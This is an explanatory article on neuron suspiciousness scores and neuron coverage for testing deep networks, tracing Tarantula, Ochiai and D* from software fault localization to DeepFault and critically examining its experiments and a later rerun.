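# Neuron suspiciousness scores and neuron coverage in the testing of deep networks

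## How fault localization ranks lines of code, and what a neuron is

Researchers use neuron suspiciousness scores and neuron coverage to test deep neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind image recognition and most other modern machine learning. Both measurements come from ordinary software testing. A suspiciousness score ranks a network's neurons, its small computing units, by how closely their activity is associated with the network's mistakes. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) introduced these scores, with formulas that software engineers already used to find bugs. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates, and its inventors proposed it as a measure of how thorough the testing has been. For both measurements, the tester treats a neuron as either active or inactive in a given test, just as a line of code either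 runs or does not.

### Failures, faults and tests

A failure is a wrong output on a particular input. A fault is whatever in the program causes failures. In ordinary code, a fault is a bug, meaning a line that was written wrongly or left out. Faulty code can run without causing a failure. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, in *An Evaluation of Similarity Coefficients for Software Fault Localization*, illustrate this with a short function that sorts fractions. When two fractions are out of order, the function should swap them, but it swaps only their numerators. Given 4/1, 2/2, 0/1, it makes a bad swap, but later swaps happen to undo the damage and the list ends up sorted. Given 3/1, 2/2, 4/3, 1/4, it fails because the damage remains. If the list is already in order, the faulty lines never run.

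A test suite is a set of inputs with known right answers. A test passes if the program's output matches the right answer, and fails otherwise. Standard tools can log which lines each test runs, and testers use that log to find code that no test has reached. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. If a suite has 80% statement coverage, it cannot expose a bug in the 20% of statements it never runs.

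In 2002 Jones, Harrold and Stasko, in *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, put the same log to work on finding bugs, by combining it with the pass and fail results. Four counts for each line hold everything their method needs:

- RF: failing tests that run the line
- RP: passing tests that run the line
- NF: failing tests that do not run it
- NP: passing tests that do not run it

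Every test adds one to exactly one of these counts, so they sum to the number of tests in the suite. Researchers call the record of which parts of a program ran during a test a program spectrum. Spectrum-based fault localization ranks those parts by how strongly running them is associated with test failure.

### Three formulas

The crudest way to use such records is subtraction, which takes the lines that a failing test ran and removes every line that a passing test also ran. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, give an example where this fails. Their program returns the middle one of three numbers x, y and z, but line 7 sets the answer to y where it should be x. Only one of six tests fails, the input 2, 1, 3, for which the program answers 1 instead of 2. The input 3, 3, 5 also runs line 7 but passes because x and y are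 equal, so subtraction removes line 7 along with every other line the failing test ran. Without that passing test, subtraction would have left only line 7.

Runs often execute faulty code and still pass. In *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007) used the Siemens set, a collection of many faulty versions of seven small C programs that most early studies in the field also used. Depending on the program, only 1.4% to 20.3% of the runs that executed the faulty code failed.

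So a useful score has to tolerate some passing tests in the faulty line's record. Tarantula, the tool that Jones, Harrold and Stasko built, did it with colour. Lines that mostly failing tests run appeared red, lines that mostly passing tests run appeared green, and mixtures fell somewhere on the scale through yellow. Jones and Harrold later turned the colour into a number between 0 and 1. With F for the number of failing tests in the suite and P for the number of passing ones, it is

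Tarantula = (RF / F) / (RF / F + RP / P)

The formula divides by F and P because failing tests are usually scarce. Suppose all 10 failing tests run a line, and so do 20 of 200 passing tests. The line doesn't look very suspicious if we compare the raw counts of 10 and 20, but it was run by 100% of the failing tests and only 10% of the passing ones, so its score is 0.91. In the program that finds the middle number, line 7 ranks first with a score of 0.83, followed by line 6 at 0.71.

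Abreu and his co-authors came at the problem from data clustering. They write the record of each piece of code as a column of ones and zeros, one entry per test, and put beside it another column that marks the tests that failed. The suspect is the code whose column most resembles the failure column. Tarantula is one way to measure the resemblance, and the literature offered plenty of others. The best performer among those they tried was the Ochiai coefficient, which they took from molecular biology, where it had served to compute genetic similarity:

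Ochiai = RF / √((RF + NF) × (RF + RP))

The Ochiai score of a line is the geometric mean of two shares, the share of failing tests that run the line and the share of tests running the line that fail, so a line scores high only if both shares are high. Abreu and colleagues tested the formula on the Siemens programs and measured how much code a programmer would have to inspect. By that measure, Ochiai improved on the next best formula by 5% on average and by up to 30% in particular cases.

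Wong, Debroy and colleagues (2014), in *The DStar Method for Effective Software Fault Localization*, proposed the last of the three, D* (read "D star"). Wong (2017), in the lecture slides *Reducing the Cost of Program Debugging with Effective Software Fault Localization*, derives it from a few intuitions. Suspicion should rise with RF, and it should fall as RP or NF grows. A coefficient that Kulczynski published in 1928, RF / (RP + NF), already behaves that way. But Wong holds that the failing tests that run a line are the soundest evidence of all and should weigh more. Doubling RF in the formula would not help, because it doubles every line's score and leaves the order as it was. Raising RF to a power does change the order:

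D* = RF^* / (RP + NF)

The star stands for the exponent, which the user picks. Wong's slides use 2, and Eniser and his co-authors use 3 for neurons.

As a small example, suppose a suite has ten tests, of which three fail and seven pass. The faulty line runs in all three failing tests and one passing test. A harmless line, such as the one that reads the input, runs in all ten. A second harmless line runs in only one test, which fails.

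| | RF | RP | NF | Tarantula | Ochiai | D*, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty line | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 / (1 + 1/7) = 0.875 | 3 / √(3 × 4) = 0.866 | 27 / 1 = 27 |
| Harmless line, runs in every test | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 | 3 / √(3 × 10) = 0.548 | 27 / 7 = 3.9 |
| Harmless line, runs in one failing test | 1 | 0 | 2 | (1/3) / (1/3 + 0) = 1 | 1 / √(3 × 1) = 0.577 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |

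Only the order of scores within a column matters, so a D* score of 27 is not comparable with an Ochiai score of 0.866. All three formulas rank the faulty line well above the line that every test runs, but they differ on the rarely run line. Tarantula ranks it first, above the real fault, because no passing test has run it and the formula doesn't account for how little evidence there is. Ochiai and D* both penalise the line because two tests failed without running it. The original Tarantula tool drew a line darker the fewer tests of either kind ran it, so it would have shown this one in dim red. The 2005 ranking used only the colour, not the brightness.

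### What a ranking is good for

The programmer reads down the list from the top until she finds the faulty line, then corrects it. Wong states the assumption that a programmer who examines a faulty line will recognise it and will not mistake a correct line for a faulty one. Researchers can then grade a method by how much code she has to read before she reaches the fault. Abreu and colleagues found that this was about 20% of the code on average for the Siemens programs, which is a real saving but still a lot to read in a large program.

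The ranking's precision depends on the tests. In the 2007 experiments, adding failing tests either improved the ranking or left it unchanged, and about six gave nearly all of the benefit. Adding passing tests could move the faulty code up or down the list, depending on the program, but had little effect beyond about twenty. Passing tests worsened the ranking when they often executed the faulty code, because the formulas lower the code's suspiciousness score for each such run.

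Some faults can't be singled out by these scores, however many tests there are. If every test runs the faulty line, passing or failing, its Tarantula score is exactly 0.5, the same as any other line that always runs. Ikeda, Okano and colleagues, in *Fault Localization with DNN-based Test Case Learning and Ablated Execution Traces*, found a real case in a Java charting library, where a faulty assignment got the same Ochiai score as many of the correct statements around it. When the fault is missing code, there is no faulty line to rank. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, report that 30% of real bug fixes only add code. In those cases, they counted a method as successful if it pointed to a place where the missing code could go.

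*Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) mentions that the literature contains more than a hundred formulas, and no single best one. The best evidence on which to use comes from Pearson and colleagues. Most earlier comparisons had used artificial bugs, planted by hand or by a tool. Pearson's group reran ten published comparisons on 3,242 artificial faults and confirmed seven, only three of them with more than a negligible effect. When they repeated the comparisons on 323 real faults from open-source Java programs, none of the ten results held up, and Tarantula, Ochiai and D* performed about equally well. The formula was one of the least important choices in the design of a method, which is a reason for caution about small differences between these three when they are applied to neurons.

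### Neurons, weights and layers

This way of ranking lines does not transfer directly to a neural network. A network that labels photographs runs nearly the same code whether it gets the label right or wrong, so almost every line would score like the line that reads the input. The label it chooses depends on a large set of numbers, often millions, that no programmer wrote.

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a separate weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function, called the activation function, to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel. One or more hidden layers follow, each taking the previous layer's activations as its inputs. In a network that sorts images into classes, the output layer usually has one neuron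 per class, and the class with the highest output is the network's answer. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, common in image networks, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer, and neurons at different positions share one set of weights.

During training, an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on many labelled examples, measuring how wrong the outputs are, and adjusting all the weights slightly to reduce that error.

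The most common activation function in networks of this kind is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into 0. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.1, inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give a sum of 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the activation is also 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.6, the sum drops to −0.7 and the activation is 0. Leaky ReLU also leaves positive sums unchanged, but it multiplies negative sums by a small number such as 0.01, so the neuron would output −0.007 in the second case.

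A line of code either runs on a given input or doesn't, but a neuron always outputs a number, so the tester must choose a threshold and count the neuron as active when its output exceeds the threshold. Zero is a natural threshold for ReLU. It would be useless for the sigmoid, an older activation function whose output always lies between 0 and 1, because every neuron would be active on every input.

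### Image sets, attacks and correlation

Much of the research on testing networks uses two small public image collections. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. MNIST is easy enough that even a small network gets about 98% of the test digits right, which leaves only about 200 failures to analyse.

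Researchers can also create failures on purpose. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. To a person, the altered image usually looks the same as the original. Most methods for making one use the network's gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed a little. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps that increase the network's error, and after each step it brings the image back within a fixed distance of the original. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer by minimising the size of the change together with a penalty for still being classified correctly.

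Many of the experiments on coverage report a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. For pairs of values x and y, such as the neuron coverage of each of fifty test suites and the number of failures each one found, the usual (Pearson) version is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 that they lie on a falling one, and 0 that there is no straight-line relation. Rank versions, such as Spearman's and Kendall's, ask only whether the two quantities put the suites in the same order. A high value does not show that one quantity produces the other. If some of the fifty suites are simply much larger than the rest, they will tend to have higher coverage and also to find more failures, and r will be high even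 if coverage has no bearing on failures among suites of equal size.

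## How DeepFault gives each neuron a suspiciousness score

DeepFault starts from a trained network and a test suite, such as the 10,000 MNIST test images with their correct digits. It scores the hidden neurons and selects the most suspicious. It then alters correctly classified images to increase those neurons' activations and checks whether the network misclassifies the altered images. Only the scoring and selection come from fault localization, and both involve little more than counting.

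### From activations to four counts

The tester runs the network once on each input, and records whether the answer was right and how large each hidden neuron's activation was. The chosen threshold then sorts the neurons into active and inactive ones for that input. After the last input, every neuron has four counts:

- AF: failures on which it was active
- AS: successes on which it was active
- NF: failures on which it was inactive
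- NS: successes on which it was inactive

Eniser and colleagues call these four numbers the neuron's hit spectrum. They correspond to RF, RP, NF and NP for a line of code.

Suppose a neuron's activations on five images are 1.8, 0.9, 0.3, −0.004 and −0.02, and the network gets the first two images wrong. With a threshold of 0, the neuron is active on both failures and on one success, so AF = 2, AS = 1, NF = 0 and NS = 2. The tester then puts these counts into Tarantula, Ochiai or D* as if they belonged to a line of code. Tarantula gives (2/2) / (2/2 + 1/3) = 0.75. The score doesn't depend on how far an activation exceeds the threshold, so 1.8 and 0.3 each count as one activation.

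The counting is fast if the tester handles many neurons at once. In *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method*, Rashedi and Schupp record which neurons in a layer are active for each image as a string of ones and zeros, then add that string to a running total for failures or for successes. On a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, this took 0.25 seconds for 1,280 images, while DeepFault's public code, which goes through the neurons one at a time, took 27 seconds. The comparison somewhat overstates the speedup, because the new version scores only one layer and the original scores them all.

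### The threshold

The DeepFault paper describes the threshold as "predefined" but never gives its value. Zero would be the obvious choice, because all the networks in the paper use leaky ReLU, whose output is above 0 exactly when the neuron's weighted sum is. Rashedi and Schupp write the threshold as δ and set it to 0 in their experiments because that already gave a reasonable spread of scores. They expect a higher value to help when most neurons are active on most inputs.

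The choice of threshold can change the scores a good deal, even when the network and images stay the same. In the five-image example, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 makes the neuron inactive on the one success where it was active. Its Tarantula score rises from 0.75 to 1, and its Ochiai score from 0.82 to 1. Raising the threshold to 1 also makes the neuron inactive on one of the failures. Its Tarantula score stays at 1, but its Ochiai score drops to 0.71.

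*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) lists this arbitrary threshold among DeepFault's weaknesses. The original method for code has no such threshold. Using a single threshold is also crude when neurons have different typical ranges. For example, a neuron whose activations range from 5 to 50 is always active at a threshold of 0, even if its activation differs greatly between failures and successes.

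### Hidden layers only, one class at a time

DeepFault gives no scores to neurons in the input and output layers. Eniser and colleagues call input neurons "correct-by-construction", since these neurons hold the data itself, such as pixels, and have no weights that training could have set badly. They also treat input neurons as always active, so the counts would be the same for all of them.

DeepFault leaves out the output layer on the grounds that its neurons only add up what the last hidden layer passes on, and so have limited influence on the decision. I don't find this convincing, because output neurons also have weights that training can get wrong. A better reason is that the outputs are the network's answer. On images of a 3, the network fails exactly when some output neuron other than the one for 3 has the highest value, so a high score for that neuron would only show that the network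 had failed, which we already know.

DeepFault also analyzes each class separately, because images of the same class tend to produce similar activations. If the classes were pooled, a neuron could get a high score just for responding to a class that the network finds hard. For example, a network might misclassify 100 of 1,000 digit images (100 of each digit), including 30 of the 8s. A neuron that is active on every 8 and on nothing else would then be active on 30 of 100 failures and 70 of 900 successes, which gives a Tarantula score of 0.79 in the pooled data. But the neuron is active on all the 8s, whether or not the network classifies them correctly, so its score within that class is 0.5, the same as that of a line of code that every test runs.

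Splitting by class bases each ranking on fewer failures. The paper's three MNIST networks classify between 95% and 96.6% of the test images correctly, which leaves an average of 34 to 50 failures per digit.

Rashedi and Schupp count over the images of one target class and say the resulting scores measure suspicion of mistakes in favour of that class. Given how they define the counts, this seems backwards. If the class is 3, a failure is a 3 that the network took for something else, so the high scores go to neurons that are active when it misclassifies a 3. Finding neurons that are active when it mistakes other digits for a 3 would require counting over images of those other digits. They mention a 2021 variant of DeepFault by Duran and colleagues that considers pairs of classes, such as 3s that the network takes for 8s, which seems cleaner.

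### Selecting k neurons

DeepFault then sorts the hidden neurons by score and keeps the k highest, where the tester chooses k. Eniser and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 on the MNIST networks, which have 150 or 160 hidden neurons each, and from 10 to 50 on larger networks for CIFAR-10.

DeepFault selects a set of neurons because a network's output combines contributions from many neurons, so identifying a single defective one would have limited value. A programmer reading a ranked list of lines can stop when she recognises the bug, but someone reading a ranked list of neurons has nothing comparable to recognise and must decide beforehand how many to select. The paper describes the selected neurons as "undertrained", meaning that their weights need more adjustment. This is an interpretation, since the counts show only that the neurons' activity is associated with failure. Hashemifar and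 colleagues point out that the list also doesn't identify individual weights. A neuron in the first hidden layer of one of the MNIST networks has 784 incoming weights, one for each pixel, and its score doesn't show which of them might be wrong.

DeepFault selects a set of neurons but scores each one separately. Suppose a network fails whenever exactly one of two neurons is active. Each is active without the other on 50 of the 100 failures, and both are active on 450 of the 900 successes. Considering the two neurons together would predict every failure, but Tarantula gives each a score of 0.5 because each is active on half the failures and half the successes. Hashemifar and colleagues object to DeepFault mainly because, they argue, it overlooks how neurons work together.

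When neurons have equal scores, DeepFault prefers those in deeper layers, closer to the output, on the grounds that deeper layers learn more meaningful representations of the input. Ties can be common, particularly with Tarantula, which gives a score of exactly 1 to any neuron that is active on at least one failure and no successes. If more than k neurons have that score, DeepFault chooses among them by depth alone. This tie-breaking rule would therefore partly explain any finding that suspicious neurons cluster in the deeper layers.

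### Three neurons, three formulas

The formulas can give very different scores for the same counts. Suppose a network fails on 100 of 1,000 test inputs and succeeds on the other 900. Neuron A is active on most of the failures but also on a third of the successes. Neuron B is active on few failures and few successes, and neuron C is active on all 1,000 inputs.

| Neuron | AF | AS | NF | NS | Tarantula | Ochiai | D*, exponent 3 |
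|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 300 | 20 | 600 | 0.71 | 0.410 | 1600 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 70 | 880 | 0.93 | 0.424 | 300 |
| C | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.316 | 1111 |

The network fails on 10% of all inputs, on 21% of those that activate A (80 of 380), and on 60% of those that activate B (30 of 50). C is active on every input, so its activity gives no information about whether the network will fail.

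Tarantula depends only on the ratio of a neuron's activity rate on failures to its activity rate on successes. For A the rates are 80% and 33%, a ratio of 2.4. For B they are 30% and 2.2%, a ratio of 13.5, so B scores well above A even though it is inactive on most of the failures. Ochiai also takes into account the share of failures on which the neuron is active, which is 80% for A and 30% for B, so B scores only slightly higher than A.

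D* puts A first and B last, because it cubes AF:

D* for A = 80³ / (300 + 20) = 512,000 / 320 = 1600

D* for B = 30³ / (20 + 70) = 27,000 / 90 = 300

A was active on 2.7 times as many failures as B, and cubing turns this into a factor of 19. A's denominator is only 3.6 times as large as B's, so A's score is more than five times as high. C also scores higher than B. It was active on 3.3 times as many failures, which becomes a factor of 37 after cubing, while its denominator of 900 is only 10 times as large.

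The exponent alone causes this reversal. With an exponent of 1, the scores are 0.25 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.11 for C, which is the same order that Tarantula and Ochiai give. An exponent of 2 puts A first and B last, though B's score of 10 is close to C's 11.1. With an exponent of 5, C comes first. So a neuron whose activity is unrelated to failure can move from the bottom of the ranking to the top, depending on which exponent the tester picks.

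Weighting AF so heavily has a rationale in ordinary code. If a program has a single faulty line, every failing test must have run it, so a line that 70 failing tests never ran can't be the fault. The argument is much weaker for a network, which may fail on different images for unrelated reasons. B could have caused the 30 failures on which it was active and had nothing to do with the other 70. I think ranking C above B is a defect of D* in this setting.

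Ochiai can have the same problem when the network is less accurate. If the 100 failures and all the rates of activity stay the same but the successes fall from 900 to 225, accuracy falls from 90% to 69%, close to the 70.1% of the least accurate CIFAR-10 network that Eniser and colleagues used. A is now active on 75 successes, B on 5 and C on all 225. Tarantula's scores don't change, because the rates are the same. Ochiai's become 0.64 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.55 for C, so it also ranks C, the always-active neuron, above B. When formulas perform differently on accurate and inaccurate networks, some of the difference may come from how they treat neurons that are nearly always active.

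### Neurons that are never active

A neuron that is inactive on all 1,000 inputs has AF = 0, AS = 0, NF = 100 and NS = 900. Tarantula and Ochiai both give 0 / 0, which is undefined, while D* gives 0 / 100 = 0. D* also gives 0 to a neuron that is active on hundreds of successes and no failures, even though there is real evidence that this neuron's activity is harmless.

The same gap appears in other uses of these formulas. In *VoxelSBFL*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) divide the space around a robot arm into small cubes and score each cube by how strongly the arm's passing through it is associated with failing the task. They define Tarantula only for elements that some test covers, and their program stores only the cubes that the arm entered in at least one recorded run, so unvisited cubes have no score.

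Suspiciousness scores can't pick out a neuron that is never active. Unlike a line of code that no test runs, such a neuron could still cause failures in the test suite. With leaky ReLU, it passes a small negative number to the next layer on every input. With any activation function, its inactivity may itself be the mistake, if training should have made it respond to something. Hashemifar and colleagues list "dead nodes", meaning that most of a network is inactive, among the typical symptoms of faulty training, with causes such as a large negative bias or an unsuitable learning rate.

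A neuron that no test image activates has no record, though different images might activate it. The test suite therefore limits which neurons a tester can suspect, and neuron coverage measures the share of neurons that the suite activates. Scoring each class separately limits the choice further, because a neuron that is active on many 8s but never on a 3 has no record for the 3s.

The formulas also fail to flag neurons that tend to be inactive when the network errs. Suppose a neuron is active on 810 of the 900 successes but on only 10 of the 100 failures. Its Tarantula score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, and Eniser and colleagues regard low-scoring neurons as more trustworthy. Yet its inactivity is a strong sign of failure. A neuron active on exactly the inputs where this one is inactive would carry the same information but score 0.9.

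## What DeepFault's experiments found

DeepFault alters correctly classified images to increase the activations of suspicious neurons. Eniser and colleagues assume that these neurons compute "degenerate information", so increasing their activations should send more of it through the network and make the network misclassify some of the images.

### Raising the suspicious neurons

For each suspicious neuron and each pixel, DeepFault computes a gradient, which measures how much the neuron's activation would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. It averages the gradients over the k neurons and moves the pixel in proportion:

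change in pixel = step × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

Here g₁ is the gradient for the first neuron, g₂ for the second, and so on. The step size is 1 for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, which Eniser and colleagues chose after preliminary runs. No pixel's value may change by more than 10% of the brightness range or fall outside that range.

Pixels in an MNIST image run from 0 to 1. If two suspicious neurons have gradients of 0.08 and −0.02 for a pixel, the average is 0.03, so the pixel brightens by that amount. If the gradients are 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.2, but the limit holds the change to 0.1. If they are 0.2 and −0.2, the average is zero and the pixel doesn't change.

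Unlike PGD, DeepFault alters an image using only the gradients of the chosen neurons, without using the correct label. The experiment is informative only because any misclassification is therefore a side effect of increasing those neurons' activations.

Altering an image usually raises the activations of the targeted neurons. On MNIST, activation rose in 97% to 99% of them when k was 5 or less, and in 91% when k was 10. On CIFAR-10 the share was around 90%. Making an altered image took about 1 second for MNIST and 24 seconds for CIFAR-10, where the time grew from 3 seconds at k = 10 to 48 seconds at k = 50. Much of that time looks avoidable, because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average activation, so a single backward pass could replace k of them.

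### Six networks and a random baseline

Eniser and colleagues used three networks for each image dataset. The MNIST networks are tiny, with five hidden layers of 30 neurons in MNIST_1, six of 25 in MNIST_2 and eight of 20 in MNIST_3. They classify 96.6%, 95.8% and 95% of the test images correctly. CIFAR_1, CIFAR_2 and CIFAR_3 are convolutional networks with between 411,000 and 1.25 million trainable parameters, and their accuracies are 70.1%, 72.6% and 76.1%.

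If the suspiciousness scores identify neurons that contribute to errors, raising the activations of high-scoring neurons should cause more errors than raising those of randomly chosen neurons. Eniser and colleagues made this their main test. For each network, formula and value of k, they altered 100 images, ten per class, or 500 over five independent runs when the neurons were chosen at random. They drew the random neurons from roughly the same layers as the suspicious ones, because a neuron close to the output may affect the result more, regardless of its score.

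The network had classified every original image correctly, so without any alteration all the accuracies below would be 1.00.

| Network | k | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| MNIST_2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| MNIST_3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| MNIST_1 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| MNIST_2 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
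| MNIST_3 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR_1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR_2 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR_3 | 10 | about 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

On MNIST, selecting neurons by suspiciousness lowered accuracy far more than selecting them at random in every row except D* for MNIST_2 at k = 1. On CIFAR-10, Tarantula did well, Ochiai did well on two of the three networks, and D* did no better than random selection. With 100 images per cell, most of these accuracies have a margin of error of 8 to 10 percentage points, so most of the differences from random selection are too large to be sampling noise, but the difference between 0.26 and 0.16 could easily be noise.

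Eniser and colleagues tested the gaps for significance with the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than in another. Tarantula and Ochiai differed significantly from random selection on all six networks at every k, and D* only on the MNIST networks. Not all of these differences favored the suspiciousness measures. On CIFAR_3 with k = 50, the network's average loss (a measure of how wrong its outputs are) was higher on the images from random neurons (0.48) than on those from Ochiai's (0.04).

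### Why random neurons get weaker in groups

As k increases from 1 to 10 on the MNIST networks, the suspicious neurons stay about as damaging as before, while the random ones become much less so. Averaged over the three networks and three formulas, the gap between them grows from 27 to 61 points.

A likely reason is that raising different random neurons requires conflicting changes to the image. Brightening a pixel may raise one neuron and lower another, so the averaged change does little for either. Suspicious neurons are active on many of the same failures, so they tend to respond to the same features. The paper's appendix supports this explanation. Altering an MNIST image to raise only the top neuron also raised, on average, between 78% and 90% of the ten most suspicious ones, depending on the formula. The gap at k = 10 therefore reflects both how harmful the neurons are and how easily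 one alteration can raise them all. The comparison at k = 1 avoids this problem and shows a smaller effect.

The size of the alterations can't explain the difference on MNIST, where the changes in brightness, added up over all pixels, came to about 40 to 42 for the three formulas and 39 for random selection. With Tarantula, nearly every altered pixel, about 400 of the 784, seems to have changed by as much as the 10% limit allowed, although Eniser and colleagues say the limit rarely constrained the alterations. The squares of the changes add up to about 3.9, and they would add up to 4.0 if every altered pixel had changed by exactly 0.1.

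On CIFAR-10, Tarantula's images moved about a third further in total than the random ones, and the largest change to any pixel averaged 19 brightness levels out of 255, against 12. Some of Tarantula's success there may come from the larger alterations. Ochiai's images moved slightly less than the random ones and still brought CIFAR_1 down to 0.16, so size is not the whole story. (The paper puts the average CIFAR-10 change at under 0.03% of the maximum possible. Two columns of its distance table appear to be swapped, and the right figure is about 0.9%, which is still small.)

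### D* and the depth of the neurons

Eniser and colleagues attribute the failure of D* on CIFAR-10 to the depth of the neurons it selected. With k = 50 on CIFAR_3, most of these neurons were in early hidden layers, unlike those Tarantula selected. They argue that deeper layers have more influence on the network's decision, so increasing the activation of neurons there is more likely to change it.

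If they are right, a neuron's position in the network explains part of the effect attributed to suspiciousness. Matching the random neurons by layer was meant to rule this out, but the results give only one random column for all three formulas. A single set of random neurons can't match the layers of both Tarantula's and D*'s selections when those layers differ this much.

On MNIST_3 with k = 10, most suspicious neurons were in layers four to eight under every formula. This is weak evidence that faults are concentrated in deep layers, because those five layers contain 62.5% of the hidden neurons and random selection would usually put a majority there too. DeepFault also breaks ties in favour of deeper layers.

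The neurons that D* picked on CIFAR-10 were also harder to activate more strongly. Depending on k, activation rose in only 65% to 81% of them, compared with 91% to 97% for the other two formulas. The experiment can't show what effect an increase would have had in the neurons whose activation didn't rise.

The formula itself may be another cause, since D* favours always-active neurons more as the number of failures grows. Suppose a neuron is active on 70% of the failures and 25% of the successes. In a class of 1,000 images with 40 failures, roughly the MNIST case, its D* score is 87, compared with 67 for an always-active neuron. With 300 failures, closer to CIFAR-10, its score is 34,900, compared with 38,600 for the always-active neuron. This explanation remains a guess until it is checked against the four counts for the neurons D* selected in the experiments.

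### A rerun with more images

Hashemifar and colleagues later reran DeepFault as a baseline for their own method, which scores chains of neurons. Their six networks had the same layer sizes and accuracies as the originals but used ReLU instead of leaky ReLU. For each network, they altered every test image it classified correctly, between 7,066 and 9,631 images. They kept DeepFault's step sizes and its 10% limit.

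| Network | k | Tarantula, 2019 | Tarantula, rerun | Ochiai, 2019 | Ochiai, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| MNIST_2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| MNIST_3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| MNIST_3 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR_1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR_2 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR_3 | 10 | about 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

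The effect is weaker in every row and almost vanishes on CIFAR_3. In the rerun, accuracy on the MNIST networks also rose with k, as it had for random neurons in 2019. On MNIST_3 at k = 10, the suspicious neurons did only slightly more damage than random ones had in the original study. That comparison is loose because the rerun used newly trained networks. The rerun also had no random baseline of its own, so it doesn't show whether suspicious neurons would still have done more damage than random ones, even though its sample was large enough to test this properly.

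Hashemifar and colleagues also report a "fault detection rate" of 89.90% for DeepFault and 96.75% for their own method. The rate appears to be the share of misclassified images that activated the neurons the method had flagged. It can't be the share of known faults that each method found, because there were no known faults. The rate is 100% for DeepFault with Ochiai on CIFAR_3, even though the network still classified more than 99% of the altered images correctly. Their own method caused more errors than DeepFault in most comparisons, but on MNIST it also altered the images 1.4 to 2.2 times as much.

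### From misclassified images to undertrained weights

Eniser and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons "are actually suspicious and, hence, their weights are insufficiently trained". Spelled out, the argument makes four claims:

1. Altering images to raise the suspicious neurons makes the network misclassify many of them.
2. The rise in those neurons causes the new errors.
3. Those neurons are therefore partly responsible for the network's original failures.
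4. Their weights are therefore insufficiently trained.

The experiments measured the misclassifications directly, and for Tarantula and Ochiai the 2019 evidence is good on most of the networks.

It is less clear that the rise in the chosen neurons' activations causes the errors, because altering an image changes activations all over the network, not just in the neurons DeepFault targets. A cleaner experiment would be to raise those neurons' activations directly, without altering the image, and check whether the network's answer changes. On MNIST, though, alterations of about the same size aimed at randomly chosen neurons caused fewer errors, so the choice of neurons matters.

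The claim that suspicious neurons caused the original failures is harder to defend. DeepFault starts with images the network classifies correctly and shows that it can alter them to cause misclassification. The failures used to compute the scores were unaltered images, and the experiment never retests them. One could test the claim by taking a misclassified 3, lowering the suspicious neuron's activation to its usual level on correctly classified 3s, and checking whether the network now classifies the image as a 3. If it did, the neuron would have contributed to that failure; if not, the neuron might only have been active alongside the real cause.

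A neuron that works correctly could also pass DeepFault's test. Suppose a neuron responds to closed loops, which helps the network recognise an 8. Among the 3s, it will be active mostly on those whose ends nearly touch, which are also the ones the network is most likely to mistake for an 8. Its suspiciousness score for that class will therefore be high. Altering a clear 3 to increase the neuron's activation means adding traces of a loop, and the network may well classify the result as an 8. The neuron is working as trained, and retraining its weights could make the network worse at recognising 8s. Scoring each class separately makes such cases more likely, because a neuron that detects features of another class tends to be active when the network misclassifies inputs from the class being scored.

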